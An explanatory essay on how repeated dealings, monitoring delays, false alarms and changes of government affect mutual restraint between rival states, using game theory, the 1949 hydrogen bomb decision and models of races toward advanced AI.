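# How repeated dealings and changes of government affect cooperation on dangerous technology

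## The problem of mutual restraint between rival states

Mutual restraint means that rival states each refrain from building, testing or deploying a dangerous technology on the understanding that the others will do the same. It can rest on a treaty or an unwritten habit. Both sides may gain, since each saves money and faces a less threatening opponent, but each may gain even more by cheating. Political scientists study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Governments also change, so leaders often have to keep promises their predecessors made.

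### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. His officials then had to decide whether to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, or "Super." David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons, put the question to Truman that November. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) and his fellow commissioners wrote that the weapon would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, that it had a better than even chance of working, and that the Russians could probably build one in about the same time. The commissioners split three to two against going ahead. Gordon Dean, who was in the minority, warned that renouncing the bomb would hand Moscow a potential monopoly. He wanted to approach the Kremlin in secret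 first and build the bomb if that failed.

The commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), had met a few days earlier under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the weapon but disagreed about what to promise. Six wanted an unconditional American commitment not to build it. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted to invite other nations into a joint pledge. They thought the pledge could work even without a control authority, because physical instruments could very probably detect another power's test.

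The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) took the opposite view, arguing that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable" and that American abstention would not stop anybody else. Truman sided with them. McGeorge Bundy, in an essay for The New York Review of Books, writes that the deciding meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, everyone nodded, and he concluded that he had no choice. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

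Soviet leaders had been reasoning in much the same way. In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, a historian of science describes how they received a report from the spy Klaus Fuchs in the spring of 1948, took it as proof of an intensive American effort, and set up a second design team, nearly two years before Truman ordered any such effort. The United States set off its first multimegaton explosion in November 1952, and the Soviet Union carried out its first thermonuclear test in August 1953.

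Bundy thinks the two governments may have missed a real chance to ban thermonuclear tests, which neither could have hidden. Neither ever raised an alternative with the other. He adds that nobody put such a choice to Truman, which is slightly too strong. Lilienthal's memorandum mentioned the conditional pledge in one sentence and set out Dean's plan for a secret approach, but nobody developed the idea into a proposal with a means of checking it. It is uncertain whether Stalin would have accepted, and Bundy finds no sign that the Soviets hesitated to develop the weapon.

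### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation in the same year as Truman's decision, devised a game that captures the President's reasoning. Each of two players either cooperates (here, holds back) or defects (here, builds). Four letters stand for what a player can get. T is the payoff for defecting alone, R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T is above R, R above P, and P above S. With the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 it looks like this, with State A's payoff first in each cell:

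| | State B holds back | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State A expects State B to hold back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back, so it builds. If A expects B to build, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back, so it still builds. A therefore doesn't need to guess B's intentions. B reasons the same way, so both states build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promises exchanged beforehand make no difference unless they change the payoffs, because a state that believes the other's promise can still get 4 instead of 3 by building.

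This kind of reasoning is older than the theory. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built alone, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if Russia built alone, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The author recommended building but, as Jervis points out, never listed the possibility that neither side would build. In their paper, the Joint Chiefs likewise considered American renunciation only as something the United States would do alone.

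Whether the hydrogen bomb was a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, and the participants were mostly arguing about S, the payoff to a side that holds back alone. The scientific advisers thought the United States could bear it, because its existing atomic bombs could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb, but the Joint Chiefs thought it unbearable. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two test programmes and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet test and still caught up. Bundy accepts this on technical grounds but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage. S may therefore be tolerable for a country but ruinous for its leader, which matters a good deal once the theory includes leaders.

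### Why states sometimes cooperate anyway

Rival states occasionally restrain themselves, which they would never do if every dealing between them were a single prisoner's dilemma. This restraint is usually called arms control, and the most widely accepted definition comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in 1961. They meant all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that aims to make war less likely, to limit "its scope and violence if it occurs", or to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. Because this definition defines arms control by its purpose, it includes limits on how many weapons states have, where troops may go, and how states may use what they have.

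Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year worldwide and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The count slightly overstates voluntary restraint because it includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. States can also sign willingly for competitive reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* gives the example of the naval agreements between the world wars, in which the United States and Britain held Japan to six tons of warship for every ten of their own.

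One reason some agreements exist is that states deal with each other repeatedly. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice over many rounds. In each round, every player makes one choice, such as setting a year's weapons budget, and may then learn what the others did. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every round, given everything that has happened so far. One strategy is to build this year if the rival built last year and otherwise hold back. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the single round above, the only equilibrium is for both states to build, even though that outcome is good for neither.

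Future rounds can influence a choice today only if the chooser cares about them. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next round is worth 2.7 today, and a payoff of 3 the round after that is worth 2.43. Receiving 3 in every round forever, starting now, is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, which is 30 when δ is 0.9 but only 6 when δ is 0.5. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the dealings will end. If rounds are a year apart, a state that values next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's and sees a 10% chance that there will be no next round has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

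The sizes of the payoffs matter here as well as their order. Theorists usually add a requirement that 2R exceed T + S, so that two states cannot do better by taking turns at cheating than by both cooperating. The values above meet this requirement, because 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

### When the danger is shared

States can also cooperate because they were never in a prisoner's dilemma. Here, a dangerous technology is one that can harm a rival, harm everyone by accident, or both. In 1949 the hydrogen bomb seemed dangerous in both ways. One bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more of an enemy's territory, and Lilienthal and his colleagues also reported a possibility that about ten of them would dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere. If a weapon harms only the rival, the payoff from building it alone (T) remains attractive, but danger to everyone lowers T because the state that builds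 it has to live with the danger too.

If T falls below R, the game becomes a stag hunt. In the story, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes stag best, so he leaves his post only if he suspects that someone else is about to. Swapping the top two numbers of the running example gives R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, which produces two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both build. A state no longer gains by building while the other holds back, but it may still build if it doesn't trust the other to hold back.

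How much trust is enough? Let p be the probability, in one state's estimate, that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth pR + (1 − p)S, and building is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is better when p is greater than

(P − S) / (R − T + P − S).

With 4, 3, 2 and 1 in their new places, that is one half.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses a model of self-improving AI to show where one game changes into the other. In the model, two parties can each start a process in which AI systems design ever better successors. Starting the process brings a party a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage r to both parties. Conitzer first assumes that two processes are twice as dangerous as one, and then assumes instead that the danger is the same however many there are, because such processes either always end in disaster or never do.

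| Assumption | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, r = 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/4 | Both gain if both go ahead |
| Risks add up, r = 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/2 | −3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Risks add up, r = 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 | −2 | −3/2 | Holding back is best whatever the other does |
| One common risk, r = 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Stag hunt |

The turning point is r = 1, where the expected damage to a party from its own process equals the benefit. Above it, no rational party would go first. But if the risk is common to both processes and the rival has already started, going second still makes sense, because holding back gives up the benefit without reducing the risk. Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between the two assumptions. If two processes carry one and a half times the risk of one, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1 and a stag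 hunt for r between 1 and 2. Above 2, holding back is best whatever the rival does.

In the version with one common risk, the formula for the trust that restraint requires simplifies to 1/r, so parties need less trust as the common danger grows. At r = 3/2, a party must be two-thirds sure that the other will show restraint, while at r = 10 it need only be 10% sure.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) rely on a similar result in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, would risk war and loss of control over the AI. They conclude that states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are evidently meant to be R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, although the printed table, on the usual reading, swaps T and S. With the intended payoffs, a state would hold back if it thought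 its rival had more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

This depends heavily on P and S being close together, which means that losing the race is hardly worse than running it. Lowering S from 0 to −9 raises the required chance from 11% to 56%. A government that thinks like the Joint Chiefs of 1949 will set S very low. Jervis remarks that a hungry hunter may chase the rabbit however much he likes venison.

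The two states may also disagree about which game they are playing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a trailing one, and assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races, a figure drawn from surveys of experts who disagree widely. Depending on how bad the catastrophe would be and how large the lead is, both states pause, both race, or they face a stag hunt. In some cases the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees its only chance to take the lead. Each government's choice depends on the danger it perceives, and a new government may perceive that danger differently.

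### What counts as a change of government

Jervis writes that decision makers who favour the status quo "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path." But successors differ a great deal, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish between changes that have quite different effects.

The mildest change of government is a new leader from the same supporting coalition, the groups whose backing a leader needs to hold office. The new leader answers to the same people and so has much the same reasons to keep or break an agreement. A new leader from a different coalition answers to other groups, who may value T, R, P and S differently, so an agreement can suddenly become unattractive even if nothing has happened abroad. A change of regime is a larger change because it replaces the rules by which anyone gains and loses power. It can bring in rulers who reject all their predecessors'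 obligations, or leave outsiders unsure who now has the authority to make a promise.

Both the United States and the Soviet Union changed leaders between the American hydrogen bomb test of November 1952 and the Soviet test of August 1953. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, replaced Truman, a Democrat, and brought a new coalition to power. Stalin died and men from his inner circle took over, so the Soviet Union kept the same coalition, under a regime that lasted until 1991. How a leader leaves office is a poor guide to whether the coalition changes. An election can return the ruling party under a new head, and a coup may only replace one general with another who has the same supporters.

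A change of leader can't always be cleanly separated from a change in the coalition behind the leader. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the same party as his predecessors, yet he changed Soviet foreign policy more than many revolutions change a country's. The distinction still matters for any claim that changes of government make a country unreliable, because a state that often replaces its leaders may have a very stable coalition behind them.

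Two questions remain. The first is when the prospect of further rounds makes restraint the better choice for a state that would cheat in a single round. The second is how a change of government on either side, or the expectation of one, affects that restraint.

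## How repeated dealings can make restraint stable

### A known last round

Two states sign a treaty that both know will lapse for good after ten years. Each year they choose whether to build a dangerous technology or hold back, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. In year ten there is no future cooperation to lose, so both build, as they would in a single round. Both governments can foresee this in year nine, and since nothing they do that year will change what the other side does in year ten, they build in year nine as well. The same reasoning then removes the reason for restraint in year eight, year seven and every earlier year back to the first. Game theorists call this backward unraveling, and it would happen even if the treaty lasted a thousand years.

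Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, concludes that cooperation needs a number of rounds that is indefinite, or at least unknown to the players. States usually meet this requirement. Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, accepts that cooperation unravels when players know which round is the last, but thinks this matters little in international politics because governments rarely know which dealing will be their last. Even after a treaty expires, the two states will normally still have to deal with each other. However, Oye expects leaders in a final term to care less about the future than those running for re-election.

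### The condition for restraint

Now remove the known end, so that after every round there is some chance of another, which δ already takes into account. Suppose State B plays grim trigger, which means that it holds back until State A builds once and then builds for ever. If A also holds back for ever, it gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). If A builds now, it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

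R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a player gains in the round when it cheats. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, which is what it loses in each later round. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is one half.

| δ | Value of holding back for ever | Value of cheating now |
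|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 22 |

B would also carry out its threat if A tested it, because once each side expects the other to build forever, neither can gain by stopping alone.

The temptation to defect can vary from round to round. If a technical breakthrough raises T to 10 for a single round, A compares 3/(1 − δ) with 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ), and the threshold for δ rises to 7/8, or 0.875. The state in the earlier example, whose δ was about 0.86 because it saw a 10% chance of no next round, would keep the agreement in ordinary years but break it in this one. It would keep the agreement through the breakthrough year only if it put that chance below 8%. If both states play grim trigger and can foresee such a year, they are back in a game with a known end, because each expects the agreement to collapse that year.

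The condition does not include S, the payoff for holding back alone, even though the Joint Chiefs and the scientific advisers were mostly arguing about S in 1949. S drops out because the calculation assumes A is certain that B will start by holding back.

### Tit for tat

Under grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation for good. The best-known alternative is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran, in which each program played all the others for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, report that 14 game theorists entered the first tournament, where the games had a fixed length. The second had 62 entries, some from readers of journals for small-computer users. In that tournament,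 each round had a 99.654% chance of being followed by another, so the expected length of a game was 289 rounds.

Tit for tat won both tournaments. Axelrod attributes this to four properties: it never defects first, it answers a defection at once, it forgives after answering, and other players can easily see what it is doing. It wins overall because it gets so many players to cooperate, even though it does not outscore the player it is matched with. However, the conditions favored cooperation. In the second tournament, δ was very close to 1, well above the grim-trigger threshold of one half for those payoffs. A strategy's score also depends on which other strategies people submit.

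Axelrod's main historical case is the "live and let live" system in the trenches of the First World War. Soldiers left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the enemy could shell theirs in return. The same small units faced each other for long periods and kept up these truces against their commanders' orders. Axelrod thought the superpowers could tacitly limit their arms race in the same way, since cooperation depends on how long a relationship will last, not on whether the parties trust each other. The comparison needs care, because one day's shelling did not change what either side could do the next day. Oye notes that repeated-game reasoning applies only if the payoffs stay much the same from round to round. Yearly military budgets come fairly close to meeting this condition, but a surprise attack does not.

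Tit for tat also has a weakness as a threat, because a state may do better by not carrying it out. If both sides play it and B cheats once, A must build in the next round while B, copying A's last move, holds back. They then swap places every round for ever, so A gets 4, 1, 4, 1 and so on, which is worth (4 + δ)/(1 − δ²). A false alarm can start the same cycle. If A overlooks the cheating instead, both sides go on getting 3, which is worth 3/(1 − δ), and this is more whenever δ is above one half. In the standing example, the threat deters a state with something to spare only if δ is above one half, so any such state would also rather not carry the threat out.

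### What the folk theorem shows

Grim trigger and tit for tat are only two of infinitely many strategies. The folk theorem describes which average payoffs players can get in equilibrium when they may use any strategy. It got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the four outcomes produces it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma that guaranteed amount is P, because a player who always defects never gets less. According to the theorem, any feasible pair that gives both players more than their guaranteed amounts can be reached in equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1, using only threats that each player would carry out.

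Mutual restraint qualifies in the standing example because it gives each state 3, compared with 2 in an open race, but much less equal arrangements also qualify. Suppose that in every five years both states hold back for three, and then State A alone builds for two. A averages 3.4 a year and B averages 2.2, which is slightly better for B than an open race. If the alternative is an endless race, B will accept this arrangement as long as δ is at least about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for equal restraint.

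The theorem does not show that patient states will cooperate, because building in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is. A state that expects its rival always to build can't gain by holding back. The theorem gives no reason to expect mutual restraint rather than this outcome, or an equal deal rather than a lopsided one. The economist Jean Tirole, whom Dal Bó and Fréchette quote, called the abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches."

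### Forgiveness after a breach

No player gains by departing from an equilibrium alone, but two governments may both gain by departing together. Under grim trigger, one breach leaves both sides, including the innocent one, with 2 a round for ever. At δ = 0.9 that future is worth 20 to each side, while returning to restraint would be worth 30, so the victim has a good reason to accept an apology. But a government that expects to be forgiven can cheat and get 4 now and 3 in every later round, which is worth 31, against 30 for never cheating. If both sides would rather renegotiate, the threat of endless punishment isn't believable and restraint fails.

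One solution is a punishment that benefits the victim. After a breach, the guilty state holds back for one round while its rival builds, and then both return to restraint. The victim gets 4 in that round, so it has no reason to call off the punishment. The guilty state gains 1 by cheating and loses 2 a round later, so it has no incentive to cheat if 2δ is at least 1. Under the same condition, it has no incentive to refuse the punishment, because refusing gains it 1 now but leads to a loss of 2 in the next round. The threshold for δ is again one half, so with these payoffs this milder strategy requires no more patience than grim trigger.

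This is hard to picture between real rivals. A government that had just been caught cheating would have to hold back while its opponent moved ahead, and trust that opponent to stop after one round. Another option is to direct the punishment at the leader who cheated, so that relations can recover under a successor.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Because the theory allows so many outcomes, economists use experiments to find out which ones people reach. Experimenters imitate a game with no known end by announcing a fixed probability that another round will follow. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), in which people play against an AI system, sets that probability at 80%, so games last five rounds on average.

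Early results were discouraging. Roth and Murnighan (1978), whose figures Dal Bó and Fréchette reproduce, had people play a single game against a programmed opponent at each probability of another round. First-round cooperation was 19% when that probability was 10.5%, about 30% when it was 50%, and 36% when it was 89.5%. In their follow-up five years later, the rates were 18%, 37% and 29%, so cooperation was not highest when the expected future was longest.

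More recent experimenters have let people play many games in a row under the same conditions, usually with a new partner each time. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on such experiments, covering 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and chances of another round. They used the data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, depending on how many games they had already played.

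| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Repetition makes a large difference, but mostly to people who have had practice. This makes the result hard to apply to states, because two rival powers have only one long relationship. The first column may therefore describe their position better than the last. However, governments have advisers and a historical record to learn from, which people playing their first game in an experiment lack.

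An uncertain ending seems to encourage cooperation in itself. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that people cooperated significantly more when the ending was random than when the number of rounds was known. Even in games of known length, cooperation unravels only partly, since people often cooperate at the start and stop near the end. But in one comparison using a different game, where players contribute to a common pool, contributions were no higher under a random ending.

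Meeting the grim-trigger condition seems to be necessary to sustain cooperation but is far from sufficient. In the pooled data, by the seventh game, 14% of people cooperated in the first round when δ was below the threshold and 49% when it was at or above it. Dal Bó and Fréchette's own earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, likewise found that cooperation fell to low levels with experience wherever it could not be an equilibrium.

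Part of the explanation is S. A player who isn't sure of the other side has to consider what happens if it holds back alone. Economists often assume for this purpose that the other player is equally likely to play grim trigger and to defect in every round. Grim trigger is then the better reply when

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S).

In the standing example this raises the threshold from one half to two-thirds. If S falls from 1 to −6 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to 0.9. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), one of the pooled papers, tested payoffs equivalent to the case where S is −6, with a 75% chance of another round. That chance easily met the grim-trigger condition, but the 20 subjects hardly cooperated.

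Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak (2008) used payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 2 and 1, also with a 75% chance of another round. Judging from participants' choices, about 40% played tit for tat, 21% played grim trigger and 30% always defected. With payoffs equivalent to 5, 3, 2 and 0, 64% always defected. Mutual restraint was still an equilibrium, but δ was now below the stricter threshold, which had risen to 0.8. The groups had only 22 and 28 people. The same three strategies account for most play in nearly all experiments where researchers have estimated strategies.

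The Joint Chiefs therefore had a point that the simple condition leaves out. A government that cannot bear to be the only one holding back needs both a long future with its rival and a fair degree of confidence that the rival will hold back from the start. Experience can provide some of that confidence. People whose previous partner had opened with cooperation were 12 percentage points more likely to open with it themselves, even though they were usually facing somebody new.

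### Bargaining over the terms

These arguments assume that both sides know what cooperation would involve. In practice they have to agree on how many weapons of each kind they may each keep, and they want different terms. Fearon (1998) bases a serious objection on this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, which models two states that bargain over terms before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to keep but can be harder to reach.

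Only two agreements are possible in the model. State 1 gets x a year from the one it prefers and y from the other, while State 2 gets 1 − x and 1 − y, so it prefers the second. Until one state gives way, they don't cooperate, and State 1 loses c₁ a year and State 2 loses c₂. Both discount the future at a rate r, and a low r corresponds to a δ near 1. The state that holds out longer permanently gets the agreement it prefers, which is worth (x − y)/r more to it than the other.

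When r falls, this prize grows, but another year of stalemate costs no more than before. Each side is willing to go on waiting only if the chance that the other will give in soon, multiplied by the prize, covers the cost of waiting. With a bigger prize, a smaller chance is enough. Both sides therefore give in more slowly, and the average wait is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Fearon's example has x = 1, y = 0, costs of 5 for each side and a discount rate of 10% a year. The average wait for agreement is one year, with a 63% chance of agreement within the first year. If the two states discounted the future at 2%, the wait would average five years and the chance of agreement in the first year would fall to 18%. These figures are for the slowest equilibrium. In other equilibria, one side may give in at once.

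Uncertainty can add to the delay. If neither state knows how much the other is losing from the stalemate, each can hold out to show that it can bear its own losses. Fearon works out a version in which each side's loss lies somewhere between 1 and 2 and only that side knows it. The average wait is about 1/r, where r is the discount rate, or roughly ten years at a rate of 10%.

Fearon thinks this explains the early Cold War better than the usual theory does. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to face each other for decades, which should have favoured restraint, yet they had an arms race. Monitoring was part of the problem, because Moscow refused on-site inspections. But in June 1955 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output," and argued that the United States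 should not give up that bargaining power for little in return. By the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which produced agreements in 1972, satellites had made monitoring much easier, and the hardest disputes were over which missiles to count and how many each side could have. Trade negotiators behave similarly. In the round of world trade talks that ended in 1967, the key concessions came just before the American delegation's authority to negotiate ran out.

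Fearon argues that states don't bargain seriously over agreements they expect to collapse. Anyone who studies only serious negotiations will therefore mostly find cases where enforcement already looked manageable, and may wrongly conclude that governments hardly worry about cheating.

Fearon acknowledges weaknesses in the model. If the two sides can compromise between their preferred terms and know each other's costs, the standard result is that they agree immediately, however long the future. If they are uncertain about those costs, greater patience lengthens delays in some models and shortens them in others. The historical evidence can also be read differently. Matthew Evangelista, whose research on the 1950s Fearon uses, concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get, which would mean there was no bargain to delay. Dulles's memo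 fits Fearon's account better, but it records only his view.

Much of the earlier theory still holds, including Axelrod's account of how states keep an agreement, because Fearon's own condition for an enforceable agreement depends on much the same factors. It is easier to meet when states are patient, detect breaches quickly, gain little by cheating and lose a lot without an agreement. Fearon adds that between equally powerful states an even division holds better than a lopsided one, because the side with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating. Oye's advice to change the payoffs and respond in kind also holds. Oye had already noticed a related problem in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves is disgraced. If they expect to play again, each may refuse to swerve now so that the other will swerve later.

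The prospect of a long future together does not necessarily make states likely to agree. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that lasting international institutions help states cooperate by showing who is complying and by making further dealings more certain. Information about compliance still helps, but greater certainty about future dealings can make agreement harder, because the longer an arrangement will last, the more reason states have to bargain hard over its terms. Fearon would pay more attention to institutions as places to bargain, where precedents and rules of procedure limit what is in dispute and a breakdown in talks embarrasses whoever caused it.

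Fearon's model also implies that states will settle faster if the benefits of cooperating will last only a limited time. Negotiators could therefore propose a short treaty, since neither side would have much reason to hold out for better terms. Both governments would still need to expect some kind of successor treaty, because if they expected cooperation to end on the expiry date, they would have little reason to show restraint before then.

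## Slow detection, false alarms and decisive leads

### How long a breach can stay hidden

Grim trigger deters a state that expects its rival to notice a breach and respond in the next round. Governments are often slower than that. Suppose State A can build in secret for k rounds before State B finds out and starts building for good. A gets T in each of those k rounds and P in every round afterwards, which is worth

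[(1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP] / (1 − δ).

Holding back for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). It is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP, which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

When k is 1, this is the ordinary grim-trigger condition. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the right-hand side is one half. At δ = 0.9, δ⁶ is 0.53 and δ⁷ is 0.48, so restraint can survive six rounds of secrecy but not seven. Holding back for ever yields 30, compared with 29.4 for six rounds of secret building followed by a race and 30.4 for seven. A bigger temptation leaves B much less time to detect a breach. If secret building yields 10 a round instead of 4, the right-hand side rises to 7/8, and restraint survives only if B discovers the breach in the first round.

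In practice, a cheat doesn't know when its rival will find out. If B has a chance d of discovering the breach in each round, A holds back when

d ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)].

At δ = 0.9 with the standing payoffs, a one-in-nine chance of detection per round is enough to deter cheating. A breach would then stay hidden for nine rounds on average, longer than the six that a fixed delay allows. The longer average can still deter because the cheat could lose everything in the first round, and early losses count for more. Monitoring therefore doesn't have to be very good to deter cheating of this kind. Vaynman notes that more intrusive monitoring makes violations more likely to be caught, and caught sooner.

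The delay also includes the time a government takes to act on what it knows. Fearon, who derives the same condition in continuous time, defines the lag as the period in which the other state can't detect the breach or can't respond to it. With the standing payoffs, the longest lag that restraint can survive is 0.69 divided by the yearly discount rate, or about seven years at 10% and 35 years at 2%. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually unwilling to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, better satellites would shorten only part of the delay. A government may also hesitate because it isn't sure it has seen a violation.

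### Punishing on doubtful evidence

Economists first worked out how to respond to doubtful evidence by studying cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, consider firms that have agreed to keep output low but can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm cheated, or only that customers bought less. The firms keep to the agreement until the price falls below a trigger level, then compete freely for a fixed number of periods before returning to the agreement.

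No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm can work that out, so each price war punishes innocent firms. They must still fight it, because if the cartel excused low prices, every member would have a reason to cheat.

The same reasoning applies to two states that receive uncertain reports about each other's weapons programmes. Let d now be the chance of an alarm in a round when one of them cheats, and e the chance of a false alarm when both hold back. After an alarm, both build for m rounds and then return to restraint. An alarm costs each state

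L = (1 − δᵐ)(R − P) / [1 − δ + δe(1 − δᵐ)],

and the arrangement deters cheating if δ(d − e)L ≥ T − R. False alarms do harm twice over in this formula. They reduce d − e, the extra risk that a state takes on by cheating, and they also reduce L, because an agreement that keeps breaking down by accident is worth less to begin with.

A government can make the alarm more sensitive by acting on weaker evidence, which raises both d and e. The figures below are invented to show the effect. They use δ = 0.9 and the standing payoffs, and the last column gives the steady payoff per round that would be worth as much as the arrangement.

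| Chance of alarm if a state cheats | Chance of false alarm | Shortest punishment that deters | Equivalent steady payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | None is long enough | 2.00 |
| 30% | 2% | 6 rounds | 2.92 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 rounds | 2.73 |
| 70% | 25% | 8 rounds | 2.44 |

A government that demands near-certain proof almost never punishes an innocent state, but it can't deter cheating. In the last row, neither state gains by cheating, yet they hold back for only four rounds on average before a false alarm sets off eight rounds of building. They therefore spend two-thirds of their time in an arms race even though neither cheated.

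The economist David Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), argues that responding to weak evidence with a mild punishment usually wastes some of the gains from cooperation, because a wider range of suspicious signals does a poorer job of separating good behaviour from bad. It is generally better to punish harshly on the signals that point most clearly to cheating and ignore the rest. For rival states, the drawback is that neither side may be able to end a harsh punishment safely.

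A more forgiving tit for tat can avoid the endless retaliation that a false alarm otherwise sets off. Suppose each state ignores a random share g of apparent breaches. A rival that cheats once gains 1 and expects to lose 2(1 − g) in the next round, so it has no reason to cheat as long as g is at most 1 − 1/(2δ). At δ = 0.9, a state can ignore 44% of apparent breaches, and a false alarm then leads to little more than one retaliation on average before one side lets a breach pass. The forgiveness has to be unpredictable, because a state that responds only to two breaches in a row allows its rival to cheat every other round. The rival then averages 3.5 per round, while the forgiving state averages 2, no more than in an open race.

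### When the two sides saw different things

In Green and Porter's model, all the firms see the same price. Rival governments rarely share their intelligence, so one may think it has seen a breach without the other knowing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, show that this difference in information matters. In their model, two states both prefer peace, but each fears that the other is an aggressor. They take turns to move first, and the second mover sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one.

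Two peaceful states eventually come to trust each other if both know when a mistake has occurred. But if only the state that made the mistake sees the false signal, one mistake in the first round can start a permanent conflict. Suppose B wrongly sees a hostile act by A and responds with one of its own. A doesn't know that B misread anything, so it concludes that B is probably an aggressor and becomes hostile too, which confirms B's fear. This happens when mistakes are rare enough that A finds it hard to believe B is merely responding to one.

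States in this model care only about the current round, so the model does not test whether threats of retaliation work. It suggests that a government should tell its rival what it thinks it has seen, even when the evidence is too weak to act on. But sharing evidence of a violation often reveals how the government obtained it, and the rival may then hide its next violation better.

### Applying this to arms races

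Arms races create many opportunities for mistakes. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list imperfect intelligence, misinterpretation, deliberate deception and governments' imperfect control over their own forces. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, simulated a race in which one state tries to slow the race without formal talks, by building less and waiting for a response.

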